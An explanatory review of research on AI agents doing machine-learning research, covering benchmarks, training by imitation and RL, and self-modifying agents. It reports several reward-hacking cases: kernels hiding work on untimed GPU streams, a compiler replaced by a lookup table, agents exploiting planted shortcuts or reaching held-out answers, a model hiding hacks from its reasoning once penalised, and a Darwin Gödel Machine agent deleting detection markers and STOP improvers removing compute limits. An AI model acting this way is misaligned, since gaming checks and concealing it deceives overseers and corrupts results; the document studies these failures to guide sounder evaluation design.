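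The table gives the median held-out score of the submitted solutions, where 0 is the starting solution's score and 1 is the target. The last column counts the environments in which the model beat the reproduced version of the paper's method in at least one session.

| Model | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Beat the paper's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.754 | 0.791 | 0.800 | 63 |
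| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.673 | 0.747 | 0.761 | 65 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.550 | 0.594 | 0.647 | 54 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.129 | 0.277 | 0.332 | 24 |

The three stronger models made most of their progress in the first session. In 84% of environments, at least one model gained more than 0.01 after that. Wang and colleagues didn't include agents that worked for three hours without a break, so their experiment can't separate the effect of the inherited notes from the effect of extra time.

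At least one model beat the paper's method in 68 of the 120 environments. This is also a best-of-many figure, since four models had three chances each, but luck probably explains little of it. The last column adds up to 206, so on average about three of the four models succeeded in each of the 68 environments, and they would rarely all be lucky on the same task. Some of the reproduced methods were easier to beat, which is a better reason for caution. The reproduced methods had a median score of 0.46 where a model beat them and 0.76 where none did. They also ran under a small computing budget, so beating one is not necessarily an advance on the original research problem.

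One series of sessions with Opus 5 looks like real progress. The task was to choose the next foothold for a humanoid robot crossing stairs, gaps and stepping stones, and the score depended on how far the robot could get within six steps. Opus 5 first judged each foothold by the single best route onwards, which scored 0.15. In the next session it averaged several of the best routes and scored 0.33. It then found that some routes relied on footholds without enough ground around them. After removing these, it went back to using the single best route and scored 0.58 on terrain it had never seen. The original rule had probably failed because taking a maximum favours options whose value has been overestimated, which is also why the best of 100 noisy scores is misleading.

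The agents were often less careful with their own measurements. In 139 sessions, the logs recorded both scores and standard errors (a standard error estimates how far a score might be off by chance). In these sessions, 73% of the improvements that Haiku 4.5 accepted were smaller than the standard error, compared with 44% for Opus 5. A gain this small can still be real, because chance tends to shift the scores of two versions in the same direction when they are tested on the same examples, so the difference between them can be more certain than either score. Still, an agent should check such a gain before building on it. By one set of labels, Opus 5 compared gains with measured variability in 46% of its sessions and Haiku 4.5 in 5%. Opus 5 assigned these labels and no person checked them, but three other models labelled a sample of sessions with a simpler scheme and found a similar contrast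 in how carefully the two models tested their changes.

Luck probably also explains part of why some final submissions scored below earlier saved versions. Picking the best saved version after seeing the held-out scores also means picking the highest of several noisy numbers.

In 22 of the 480 series of sessions, the agent reached held-out material or another run's graded record. The true number may be higher, since the count relies on what the transcripts show. Excluding these 22 series changes no model's median score by more than 0.006.

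### Forms of reward hacking

Reward hacking in research tasks can take several forms. Information about the test answers may get into the solution, or the grader may fail to measure part of the work. A solution may do only what the tests check. An agent can also mislead in its write-up, for instance by reporting only its luckiest run.

*CUDA-L1* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model to write faster GPU kernels, but its timing method was flawed. A GPU can process several streams of work in parallel, and the timer monitored only the main one. Of the 250 kernels the model produced, 82 (32.8%) ran work on the other streams and so appeared faster than they were. The overall speed-up appeared to be 18x.

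*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a program that does only what the tests check. Each of its 30 programming tasks has visible tests, which check features one at a time, and hidden tests, which combine them. An agent asked to write a compiler instead wrote a 2,900-line table that matched the visible test programs to stored outputs. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure compared only visible scores, so it chose the table.

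Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, agents built features that worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the code for grouping results couldn't find columns that came from joining two tables. Zhao and colleagues count both cases as reward hacking, since they define it by the gap between visible and hidden scores. That definition is reasonable for deciding whether to keep a program, because neither program does its job, but it is less useful for judging whether the agent was trying to cheat.

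### Whether a faster kernel makes training faster

An earlier experiment by Zhao and colleagues applies the same idea to routine work at AI laboratories. On 43 tasks, an agent rewrote a GPU kernel and saw how fast it ran in isolation. The researchers then put the kernel into complete training runs and measured how much data they processed per second. They counted a case as reward hacking if the kernel ran faster in isolation but training didn't speed up, or if the training test failed.

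By this definition, 73.8% of the optimisations were reward hacking. The problem got worse as searches got longer. The share of tasks with a faster kernel exceeded the share with faster training by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 points after 100. Easy, legitimate gains probably come early, after which a search scored only on the kernel's isolated speed will increasingly select changes that improve nothing else.

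Some of the exploits were crude, such as disabling the gradients that a model needs in order to learn. Others made the kernel fast only for a narrow range of input shapes. But the definition also catches honest work with a very small effect. If a kernel takes up a fraction $f$ of training time and becomes $s$ times faster, the whole run becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

Doubling the speed of a kernel that takes up 5% of training time makes training only 2.6% faster, and noise can hide a gain that small. Because the cut-off is zero improvement, even a harmless kernel with no effect on training speed would count as hacking about half the time. The 73.8% figure therefore probably overstates how often agents cheat, but it is still good evidence that a kernel's speed-up measured in isolation is a poor guide to faster training.

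Zhao and colleagues also had the agent review its own search history for signs of reward hacking, but the results are hard to interpret. Reviewing after a random 15% of steps cut the hacking rate from 78.5% to 61.5%, but reviewing after 10% or 20% did not reduce it, so some of the effect may be chance. Reviewing after every new best score cut the rate to 59.1%, but on programming-contest problems the same rule raised it from 44.1% to 64.8%. Changing the agent's code may work better than adding reviews, since Srikanth and colleagues found less hacking in their rewritten agents on a version of the kernel test.

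### Shortcuts planted on purpose

In ordinary research it is hard to know whether a shortcut was available, so Prasad and colleagues planted one in each of three tasks. The agent gets a table with 50 numeric features per row and tries to improve its score on a public test set. Its score on a hidden test set without the shortcut shows whether the improvement was real.

In one task, each row belongs to an entity, such as a user or a device, and the agent has to predict

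$$y = \beta^\top x + b_e + \text{noise}$$

Here $x$ stands for the features, $\beta$ for weights that the agent can learn, and $b_e$ for an offset that is specific to the entity and unrelated to the features. The same entities appear in the training data and the public test set, so the agent can recover an entity's offset by looking up its past values. This doesn't work on the hidden set, where every entity is new. In another task, public test rows have near-copies in the training data, so copying the answers from those near-copies works only on the public test set. The remaining task has coin-flip labels, so an honest agent should report that there is nothing to learn.

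Across seven agents, two AI judges classified 57.1% of runs as reward hacking. The rate was 82.5% for the lookup task, 72.5% for the near-copies and 16.3% for the coin flips. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, at 76.1%. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest, at 20.8%, partly because more than half of its runs recorded no experiments.

It is debatable whether all of this counts as hacking. In half the runs, the instructions were to get the best score without using the public test answers, with no mention that the solution should work for new entities. A company that wants predictions about its existing customers would be happy for an agent to use their past records. The other half of the runs are stronger evidence of hacking because the prompt included a warning against leakage, duplicates and overlapping entities. The hacking rate in those runs was still 54.0%, only 6.2 points lower than without the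 warning. The warning reduced the rate by 24.4 points for GPT-5.4 and made no significant difference for four of the other models.

For six of the seven agents, the records of at least 88% of hacked runs showed some awareness of the shortcut, so lack of awareness doesn't seem to be the main problem. The agents sometimes questioned whether the shortcut was valid and sometimes presented it as a successful strategy.

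Prasad and colleagues also tried asking agents to judge the validity of each experiment as they logged it. A preliminary trial on a different task had looked promising, with agents cheating in two of three runs normally and in none of three when told to log their experiments. On the planted shortcuts, the hacking rate was 56.3% with this instruction and 55.6% without it. With so few runs, the preliminary result could easily have been chance.

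### When a penalty reaches the model's reasoning

If warnings don't work, a developer might penalise shortcuts during training. The penalty could apply to the reasoning that models write before they act, since this text often reveals a hack. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which Google accidentally applied the penalty to this reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often hacking-related terms appeared, fell by 61%, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

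If the signs in the solutions track the number of hacks, there were about 126 hacks by the end for every 100 at the start, and the number not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11 to about 46. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, hacking-related language stayed roughly constant, which is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in such language. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures and adds that Gemini models control the content of their reasoning better than OpenAI's do, which might make it easier for them to hide hacks.

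OpenAI had found something similar in March 2025. *CoT Monitoring* reported that adding a monitor of the model's reasoning to the training reward at first made agents more capable and better behaved. With too much of this training, agents learned to hide their intent while still reward hacking at a significant rate.

A framework in *predicting when rl training breaks chain of thought* helps explain this. Rewards on the reasoning are dangerous when they conflict with the reward for the task, and much less so when the two are aligned or unrelated. In Google's run, the task presumably still rewarded successful shortcuts while the penalty made it costly to write about them. Training could satisfy both by producing a model that took shortcuts without mentioning them. (Whether training also teaches models to seek reward more generally is a separate safety question.)

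### What designers can do about it

A designer who finds a hack in an agent's reasoning should therefore fix the environment and leave the reasoning out of the reward. If a timer misses parallel work, for example, the designer can change it to time all of the work. Penalising submitted code that breaks the rules is safer than penalising thoughts, because the grader is supposed to judge the code. Wang and colleagues have a separate model inspect each submission and give a score of zero to any that breaks the task's rules. Their grader also loads the test data into memory and deletes the file before the submitted code runs.

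Adding visible tests is less reliable. When Zhao and colleagues let agents see tests that combined several features, the gap between visible and hidden scores fell from 35 points to 9 on a database task but grew by 25 points on the compiler task. More tests help an agent that could have built the right thing but had no reason to, but they may do little if the task is too hard for it.

The hidden test should resemble the way people will use the result. A random sample of the same rows would not have exposed the lookup in the planted-shortcut task, because it would have contained the same entities. Standard tests also missed a problem in a compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under continuous human supervision. The compiler passed the whole suite its developers had relied on, which contained more than 900 valid programs. On SpecBench, it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden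 ones. Nearly all of the difference came from invalid programs that it should have rejected, which the standard suite never included.

The most realistic tests often take the longest. Timing a kernel in isolation takes moments, while a complete training run can take days, so designers may have to reserve the full test for a few finalists and withhold the results from any agent still working on the task.

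## Training an agent on research environments

To test an agent, an environment only has to produce a score that people can trust. Training also requires a way to turn the agent's experience into better weights. The easiest way is imitation, which needs only a set of good attempts. Reinforcement learning (RL) needs a reward for every attempt, and in research each reward may take hours of computing. Training is hardest when no script can score the work and the reward has to come from a judgement, often the model's own.

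### Imitating a stronger model

Cai and colleagues ran GPT-5 on their 555 generated tasks and collected about 34,000 trajectories. They compared two filters for choosing which ones to imitate. The first measures how far an attempt's score $s$ lies from the average for that task, in standard deviations,

$$z = \frac{s - \mu}{\sigma}$$

and discards attempts below a threshold. The second keeps only attempts that beat the starting solution, and it worked better. A likely reason is that $z$ is relative, so on a task that GPT-5 never improved, the first filter still keeps the best of the failures. Cai and colleagues also dropped trajectories longer than 32,768 tokens, because leaving these out gave better results than cutting them short. About 17,000 trajectories remained.

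They used these to fine-tune Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, then tested the models on MLGym, a set of 13 machine-learning tasks. The table shows AUP, which combines results from tasks scored in different units. The ± figures are standard deviations across three evaluation seeds.

| Model size | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 0.911 ± 0.010 | 0.963 ± 0.024 | 5.7% |
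| 8 billion | 0.892 ± 0.037 | 0.973 ± 0.066 | 9.1% |
| 14 billion | 0.929 ± 0.020 | 0.984 ± 0.036 | 5.9% |

The 8-billion-parameter model had the largest gain but also the least certain one, at slightly less than twice its standard error, compared with about 3.5 times for the 4-billion model. When Cai and colleagues repeated the training with three different seeds, the average gains were 4.4% for the 8-billion model and 4.0% for the 14-billion model.

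Much of the improvement came from producing a valid solution more often. The untrained 8-billion-parameter model did so in 21 of 39 runs, and the trained one in 38. On predicting house prices, where both always produced a valid solution, the score rose only from 0.899 to 0.914. Untrained models often repeated the same failing edit until they ran out of steps, while the trained models had mostly learned to try something else.

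Some of the scores, however, are implausibly high. On CIFAR-10, a standard image-classification test, the trained 14-billion-parameter model averaged 0.667 over three runs, one of which was invalid and counted as zero. The other two must have had 100% accuracy, which even the best image classifiers don't reach. Its image-captioning results are consistent with two perfect runs and one ordinary one, and a perfect run requires matching the reference captions word for word. The agents probably found the test answers. They may have learned to do this from the training data, since at least one of the generated tasks lets an agent load the answers, and a filter that selects for high scores would keep attempts that did so. It is unclear how much of the gain on MLGym would remain without these runs.

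On MLAgentBench, which uses different code and graders, the average normalised score rose from 0 to 0.10 for the smallest model, from 0.04 to 0.22 for the middle one and from 0.13 to 0.42 for the largest. Scores varied widely between runs. For example, the trained 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.43, 0.22 and 0 on its three runs. On autoresearch, the trained models' first proposed settings gave about 5% better bits per byte than the comparison models. Choosing good settings once is a useful skill, but it is a small part of running a research project.

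Cai and colleagues also replaced GPT-5 with a weaker teacher, Qwen3-32B, on the same tasks. Of its 6,000 trajectories, 2,100 passed the filters. The 8-billion and 14-billion models gained 3.0% and 3.2%, or about 0.03 in AUP, while the standard deviation across seeds was 0.4 to 0.5. Comparing the models seed by seed removes some of this noise. The 14-billion model improved on all three seeds, but the 8-billion model improved clearly on one, got worse on another and hardly changed on the third. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that a less capable teacher is good enough.

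Imitation trains a model to predict what the teacher did next, including mistakes in attempts that succeeded anyway. Filtering out bad attempts can make the student better than the teacher's average, but it can't supply a strategy the teacher never tried. A laboratory that already has the best model has no stronger teacher to imitate. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't directly train exploration or scientific novelty, and suggest RL as the next step.

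### Rewarding experimental results

In RL, the model learns from its own attempts. *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Yang, He-Yueya and Liang, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, on 12 Kaggle contests from MLE-bench. The model writes a complete program, the environment runs it, and the reward is the contest score, generally between −1 and 1. A program that fails completely gets −10. To give partial credit, a frozen copy of the model adds print statements to the program, and each stage the program reaches, such as loading the data, adds 0.1 to the reward. If the model being trained wrote these statements, it could learn to print "loaded data" without loading anything.

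The trained model did better than several much larger models on 8 of the 12 contests, and beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 22% on average. This comparison favours the trained model, because the grader that supplied the rewards also computed the final scores, and the results are the best of 128 programs. Yang and colleagues also trained a separate copy of the model for each contest, so their results show that RL can find good solutions to a problem the model trains on, but not whether it makes the model better at new problems.

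Without a correction, training favoured quick experiments. On a text-classification contest, the model settled on a simple logistic regression that ran in under a second and scored 0.64, although slower programs scored higher. Many programs run in parallel, and training updates the model as results come in. If half the programs take one minute and half take ten, the model learns from many one-minute programs before the first ten-minute result arrives. Slow programs are also more likely to hit a time limit.

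Yang and colleagues correct for this by multiplying each update by the program's running time $\Delta t$:

$$\nabla J = E\left[\Delta t \cdot \nabla \log \pi(a \mid s) \cdot \hat{A}\right]$$

Here $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the model writes program $a$ in situation $s$, and $\hat{A}$ is how much better than expected the program did. A ten-minute program gets ten times the weight of a one-minute program. The derivation assumes the number of results is inversely proportional to running time. This assumption seems too strong, because a worker that waits for every program to finish will eventually return as many slow results as fast ones. In practice the correction helped the model find slower and better methods, though average running time still fell during training.

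Tian and Yang (2026), in *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, instead charge the agent for time. If $r$ is the score, $\delta$ the running time and $\hat\rho$ an estimate of the reward that good behaviour earns per minute, the reward for training is

$$\tilde{r} = r - \hat\rho\,\delta$$

If $\hat\rho$ is 0.01 per minute, a program that scores 0.80 in 10 minutes gets 0.70 after the time penalty, while one that scores 0.85 in 30 minutes gets 0.55. With equal time budgets, this method did 19.2% better on average than ordinary RL across 20 of 22 MLE-bench tasks. The two papers are compatible, since quick programs should win when they are worth more per minute, but not just because their results arrive first. The time penalty could still discourage useful research. An experiment that settles a question for a whole project may take a week, and its own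 score won't reflect what it saves later.

### Crediting one decision among hundreds

Yang and colleagues' model wrote one program per attempt, but an agent that works for hours makes hundreds of decisions and often gets only one score at the end. When there is only a final score, GRPO, which compares whole attempts at the same task, gives every action in an attempt the same credit, so a good score also reinforces the bad decisions along the way.

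These errors average out over enough attempts, but the number needed can be large. Suppose an agent makes 200 independent choices between two options, and each choice shifts the final score up or down by the same amount $a$. The score's standard deviation is $a\sqrt{200}$, or about $14a$, while the difference between the options in any one choice is only $2a$. It takes about 800 attempts for that difference to be twice its standard error.

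Zhou and colleagues make each attempt more informative by rewarding milestones. An attempt on one of their small synthetic tasks can earn up to 0.1 for using the required format, 0.3 for a valid submission, 0.1 for beating the median competitor, 0.2 for reaching bronze standard, another 0.2 for silver and 0.1 for gold. These rewards add up, so a correctly formatted, valid submission below the median gets 0.4, and one at bronze standard gets 0.7. This separates mediocre attempts from failures, but it doesn't identify which decisions raised or lowered the score.

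They tested the resulting models on 22 real Kaggle contests. The table shows the number in which each model earned a medal.

| Model | Untrained | After imitation | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 3 | 5 | 6 |

RL did best at every size, but only by one or two contests. The comparison also favors RL, which had 848 tasks, while imitation used Claude 4.5 Sonnet's attempts at 60. Combining the methods seems sensible for small models. When the 8-billion-parameter model imitated Claude before RL, it produced valid submissions on 91% of contests instead of 64%, but won the same number of medals.

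### A better average without a better best result

*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang et al., 2026) used RL to train Qwen3-30B to propose research ideas. The model suggested changes to a training method, and an automated system wrote the code and ran the experiment. One problem was to improve GRPO for training a small model in mathematics, with accuracy as the reward. The other was to train a small language model to the lowest loss in 25 minutes, with one divided by the loss as the reward. Ideas that failed to run got a reward of zero.

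Training raised the average result but not the best one. On the mathematics problem, average accuracy rose from 25.3% to 34.3% over 40 rounds. This was still below the unmodified method's 48.0%, partly because failed ideas count as zero. The best score in each round fluctuated with no clear upward trend.

On the language-model problem, training made the ideas much less varied. At the start, 51 of 128 ideas were versions of two simple changes: using a different normalisation layer, or averaging the model's weights over the course of training. By the end, 119 of 128 were. The model also reasoned for less time before proposing an idea. Si and colleagues suggest this was because longer reasoning led to more complex ideas, whose code failed more often. They briefly tried penalising similar ideas and rewarding longer reasoning, but saw no clear gains.

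RL optimized the average score, as its objective specified. Suppose a safe idea always scores 0.5, while a risky one scores 0.9 a tenth of the time and otherwise scores 0. The risky idea averages 0.09, so ordinary RL will train the agent to avoid it. But a researcher who can try 20 such risky ideas has an 88% chance of getting at least one 0.9, and research usually depends on the best result.

*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) changes the objective to favour high scores:

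$$J_\beta = \log E\left[e^{\beta R}\right]$$

When $\beta$ is close to zero, this ranks ideas by their average reward $R$, and as $\beta$ grows, it moves towards ranking them by their maximum reward. With $\beta = 10$, the safe idea above gets 5.0 and the risky one 6.7, so training would favour the risky one. A large $\beta$ can make early training unstable. The method also trains a model on the problem it is trying to solve, so a good result may mean that the model found a better solution to that problem without becoming a better researcher.

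Si and colleagues got better results from a search that didn't change the models' weights. Claude and GPT-5 models proposed ideas, received the results, and then combined successful ideas or tried new ones. The best mathematics method reached 69.4%, compared with 68.8% for the best student in a Stanford class with the same assignment. On the language-model problem, the best solution reached a target loss in 19.7 minutes, down from 35.9, but the human record was 2.1 minutes. The search used stronger models than the RL runs, so the two methods can't be compared directly. Still, the results suggest that training a model on experiment results is not always the best use of a fixed number of experiments.

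### What one pass of training costs

Consider an illustrative collection of 1,000 research tasks. If an agent makes eight attempts at each, and an attempt takes five GPU-hours, one pass through the collection takes

$$1{,}000 \times 8 \times 5 = 40{,}000\ \text{GPU-hours}$$

At $3 per GPU-hour, that costs $120,000. Checking the same number of answers to math problems, at one second each, would take a little over two hours on one ordinary processor. Neither figure includes the compute needed to generate the model's text. RL often needs many passes, and a developer will want to repeat the whole run after finding a mistake.

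Real experiments reach this scale quickly. In Si and colleagues' language-model problem, each round tested 128 ideas, and each idea ran on eight GPUs for up to 25 minutes. The 68 rounds could therefore have used about 29,000 GPU-hours on this one task.

Agents can skip some experiments if a model can predict which ones are worth running. *AI Research Preference Models* (2026) adds a model that chooses among proposed experiments before the agent runs them. With this model, agents matched their usual 24-hour performance in about 15 hours. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) draws on 2,600 past experiments that took more than 171,000 GPU-hours, or about 66 each. Knowledge from these experiments helped language models rank new changes in the same environment. When the models chose which experiments to run, this knowledge increased the best gain by 15.8%, and knowledge from other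 environments increased it by 11.6%. But a predictor trained on past results may reject unusual ideas, which would make the loss of variety worse.

### When small experiments mislead

The other way to save computing power is to make every experiment smaller. For 1,000 tasks, with eight attempts at each and 20 program runs per attempt, Zhou and colleagues' tiny datasets would cut the total running time from about 8,700 hours to 640.

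A small experiment is a good substitute for a large one if both rank methods in the same order. The order can change when methods improve at different rates as computing power increases. Suppose method A starts with 8% less error than method B, but each tenfold increase in computing power cuts A's error by 10% and B's by 15%. B overtakes A once the experiment uses about 29 times as much computing power. An agent trained only on the small experiment would learn to choose A, and repeating that experiment wouldn't reveal the mistake.

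Techniques that prevent a model from memorising a small dataset may do little when data is plentiful, and good settings for a small model may be wrong for a large one. Si and colleagues say they did not test whether their best ideas work at larger scale or on other datasets. Wen and colleagues tried one of their agents' best ideas on a production model, and the gain was too small to distinguish from noise.

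Designers could run each experiment at two or three sizes and reward methods whose advantage holds or grows as size increases. This takes more compute than a single small run, and they would still have to extrapolate to the largest models. They could use a few large runs to check whether the rankings from small runs are correct, even if there are too few large runs to train on.

### Training without a numerical result

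Many research tasks, such as planning a study, have no score that a script can compute. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write research plans without running any experiments. A language model read published papers and extracted from each one a research goal and a rubric, which is a list of features that a good plan should have. One goal was to improve the documentation that language models read before using software tools. One feature in its rubric was a way to decide when to stop revising.

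A frozen copy of the original model graded each plan against ten rubric items and seven general rules, such as having no overlooked flaws. An item counted only if the plan satisfied it and the relevant part of the plan broke none of the rules. The score was the fraction of items that counted, so a plan with seven got 0.7. The grader can give useful feedback to a model of equal ability because only the grader has the rubric.

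In early runs the plans became much longer, since a long plan has more chances to satisfy an item and model judges tend to prefer long answers. Goel and colleagues then limited the length of the final plan but allowed unlimited reasoning beforehand. After this change, machine-learning experts preferred the trained model's plans for 70% of research goals. This is good evidence that the plans read better to specialists, but weaker evidence that they would lead to better research. Si and colleagues cite earlier studies in which language models' ideas looked convincing but proved ineffective when people carried them out.

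Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*, went further and removed the outside rubric. In their method, MASS, one model does the research, judges the results and improves the way it organises the work. They started with Qwen3.6-27B and 12 research tasks in finance, pharmacy and robotics, and kept three tasks for testing. Each cycle has two stages:

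1. The model writes a workflow, which divides the task among several copies of itself and specifies what each copy must report back. It carries out the workflow, compares the result with its best previous result, and uses its own criticism to revise the workflow.
2. The model runs the best workflow 18 times on each task and judges the results in pairs. The 15 highest-ranked trajectories become training data, with the workflow removed from the original prompt.

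Removing the workflow teaches the model to organise work in this way without instructions. In an audit of 110 trajectories per model, the original model successfully delegated work to a copy of itself in 1 trajectory, compared with 48 after the first cycle and 87 after the second.

Two outside models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, compared the results on the three test tasks. They preferred the first-cycle model to the original in 53.9% of judgements and the second-cycle model in 69.9%. On MLR-Bench, a public test of open-ended research, the score rose from 1.58 to 2.40. The changes on DSBench, which tests data analysis, and Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, were within the noise.

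Lee and colleagues emphasise that the score per output token was 1.2 to 1.6 times as high on four research benchmarks. This efficiency gain is real, but the DSBench score itself rose by only 2%, so nearly all of the gain on that benchmark came from shorter output.

### When a model grades its own work

A model that judges its own research can reinforce its mistakes, because it judges the work with the same beliefs it used to produce it. Random errors in judging do limited harm because good trajectories are still overrepresented in the training data, even if some bad ones get in. A consistent bias does more harm. If the model overrates long reports, it will select trajectories that contain them, and training on those will make the next model write more long reports. The next model may also favour long reports more strongly as a judge, and no score inside the loop will fall as this happens.

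Two cycles of MASS produced no obvious drift of this kind. The model's verdicts matched the outside judges' 73% of the time at first, 91% after one cycle and 93% after two, although Lee and colleagues trained it only to do tasks. It also improved at writing workflows. When the original model carried out its own workflows and the first-cycle model's, the outside judges preferred the results from the first-cycle model's workflows in 64% of comparisons.

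But agreement between language models doesn't guarantee accuracy. The outside judges may share some of the model's biases, and GPT-5.5 also wrote the 12 tasks. Public benchmarks provide a partly independent check, and the gains there were smaller. A longer run would benefit from having experts review a sample of the model's verdicts in each cycle, and from repeating some of the experiments to check the reported results.

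### Which gains carry over to unfamiliar research

Training can teach an agent habits that suit one harness instead of a general skill. Zhou and colleagues tested for this on MLE-Dojo, a set of 62 Kaggle tasks, with a harness the models had not seen in training. The 30-billion-parameter model produced a valid submission on 71% of tasks before training, 18% after imitation learning, and 84% after RL. In a different harness, AIDE, RL led to more valid submissions but barely improved the model's ranking against human competitors.

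Imitation doesn't always fail this way, since Cai and colleagues' students did transfer to MLAgentBench. Their training set was far larger and more varied than Zhou and colleagues' 60 tasks, which probably helped. Cai and colleagues also found no close matches between their generated tasks and the test tasks, so the students probably didn't improve by memorising particular problems.

Agents can carry experience between tasks without training, by saving notes and code. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) tested five frontier agents on nine families of related tasks. On average, saved experience helped them find stronger solutions sooner. Under stricter comparisons, only Claude Sonnet 4.6 still benefited substantially. If notes achieve most of what training would, they do so with much less compute, but an agent has to recognise when an old lesson doesn't apply.

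The evidence for transfer is best for basic engineering: producing valid submissions, recovering from errors and making standard improvements. It is much weaker for finding new methods, where Si and colleagues saw no improvement in the best ideas. Most of the models trained in these experiments had between 3 and 30 billion parameters and often failed at steps that frontier models handle easily. In Cai and colleagues' tests, frontier models mostly avoided repetitive editing but often scored below the starting solution, so training that mainly prevents broken submissions would do little for them.

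Frontier models might also gain more than small ones, since they succeed often enough on much harder tasks to learn from their own attempts. Zhou and colleagues' 30-billion-parameter model learned to produce valid submissions from RL alone, while the smaller models benefited from imitation training first. This suggests that RL works better on stronger models, but three sizes of one model family are too few to predict how much frontier models would gain. Settling the question would require training a frontier model on research environments and comparing it with a copy without that training, on problems from a different source.

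## Letting a research agent rewrite its own code and retrain its own model

In most of these training experiments, people designed the procedure and the agent produced the attempts used for training. An agent can also do some of the design work by editing its own harness, or by preparing data and running a training job on its own model. The parts it is allowed to change determine what it can improve and what it can break.

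| What the agent may change | What this allows | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and memory | Quick changes to how the model approaches a task | A wrong lesson stays in the notes, or a rewrite deletes an instruction that mattered |
| Harness | New tools, search methods and checks | A bad edit can leave the agent unable to edit code |
| Training data | New habits in the model itself | The model learns mistakes in the examples or their format |
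| Weights, including the training method | Lasting changes to what the model can do | A gain in one skill can damage others |
| The whole development process, including tests and the choice of versions to keep | Changes to the improvement mechanism | The agent can raise its grade by weakening the test |

The best-known experiments have not changed the model's weights, probably because retraining is slower and harder to check than editing the harness. A training run can take hours, and nobody can read a change to billions of weights, whereas a person can read a harness edit and undo it in minutes.

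### Coding skill as a stand-in for self-improvement skill

STOP is an early and very simple example. Its "improver" is a short program that takes a piece of code, asks a language model for better versions, scores them and returns the best one. Since the improver is also a piece of code, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, ran it on itself:

$$I_t = I_{t-1}(\hat{u},\ I_{t-1},\ L)$$

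Here $L$ is the language model, and $\hat{u}$ is the average score of the solutions that an improver produces on ordinary tasks. The task in the main experiment was to work out which bits in a string determine its label when some labels are wrong. The score on new instances rose over three rounds with GPT-4 but fell with the weaker GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, so the loop only helps if the model is good enough to begin with. One improver that had been improved only on this task also did better on five others, though the gains varied widely. Its score rose from 21.2% to 75.1% on a standard logic problem but only from 20.6% to 22.1% on an assignment problem.

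Zelikman and colleagues first put the compute limits in the improver's prompt, but later versions of the improver removed them. The researchers then moved the limits into the description of the score. They also point out that an improver that does better on ordinary tasks is not necessarily better at improving itself.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) narrows that gap by using tasks that resemble self-improvement. It starts with a simple coding agent built on a fixed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In each of 80 rounds, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent reads the logs of its own attempts at a coding benchmark, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The new version joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. This mattered because two of the best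 agent's ancestors had scored lower than their parents.

The best score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages. Some of the changes were ordinary engineering, such as adding a tool that replaces one passage in a file instead of overwriting the whole file.

The system measures how well an agent fixes code, not how well it improves agents, on the assumption that the two go together because editing an agent is a coding task. Some evidence supports this assumption, since progress tapered off early when the original agent made all the edits. But implementing a feature well is a different skill from knowing which feature is worth implementing. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović et al., 2026) notes that an agent's own success rate is a poor predictor of how well its descendants do. The Huxley-Gödel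 Machine, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) places next in this line of work, therefore picks parents by the success of all their descendants.

In a side experiment, the Darwin Gödel Machine produced a clear case of reward hacking. Claude sometimes wrote out an imaginary tool call and its result instead of running the tool. To catch this, Zhang and colleagues had the agent's code log special markers whenever a real tool ran, and a hidden detector checked whether the model had copied the markers into its own text. After only two modifications, one version got a perfect score by removing the markers, despite an instruction not to change them, so the detector had nothing to find. Hiding the detector made such hacks less frequent, but the detector still depended on code that the agent could edit.

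### Making the improvement procedure editable

Getting better at a task other than coding, such as writing poems, does not make an agent better at editing its own code. The Darwin Gödel Machine also relies on a fixed, human-written procedure to turn past failures into an instruction about what to change. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes this procedure editable too. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which can rewrite any part of the program, including itself.

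Hyperagents improved their score from 0 to 0.71 at predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper, measured on held-out papers. The original Darwin Gödel Machine stayed at 0, and a version that people had customised for the task reached 0.59. The difference between 0.71 and 0.59 was not statistically significant, but the hyperagents reached their score without that customisation.

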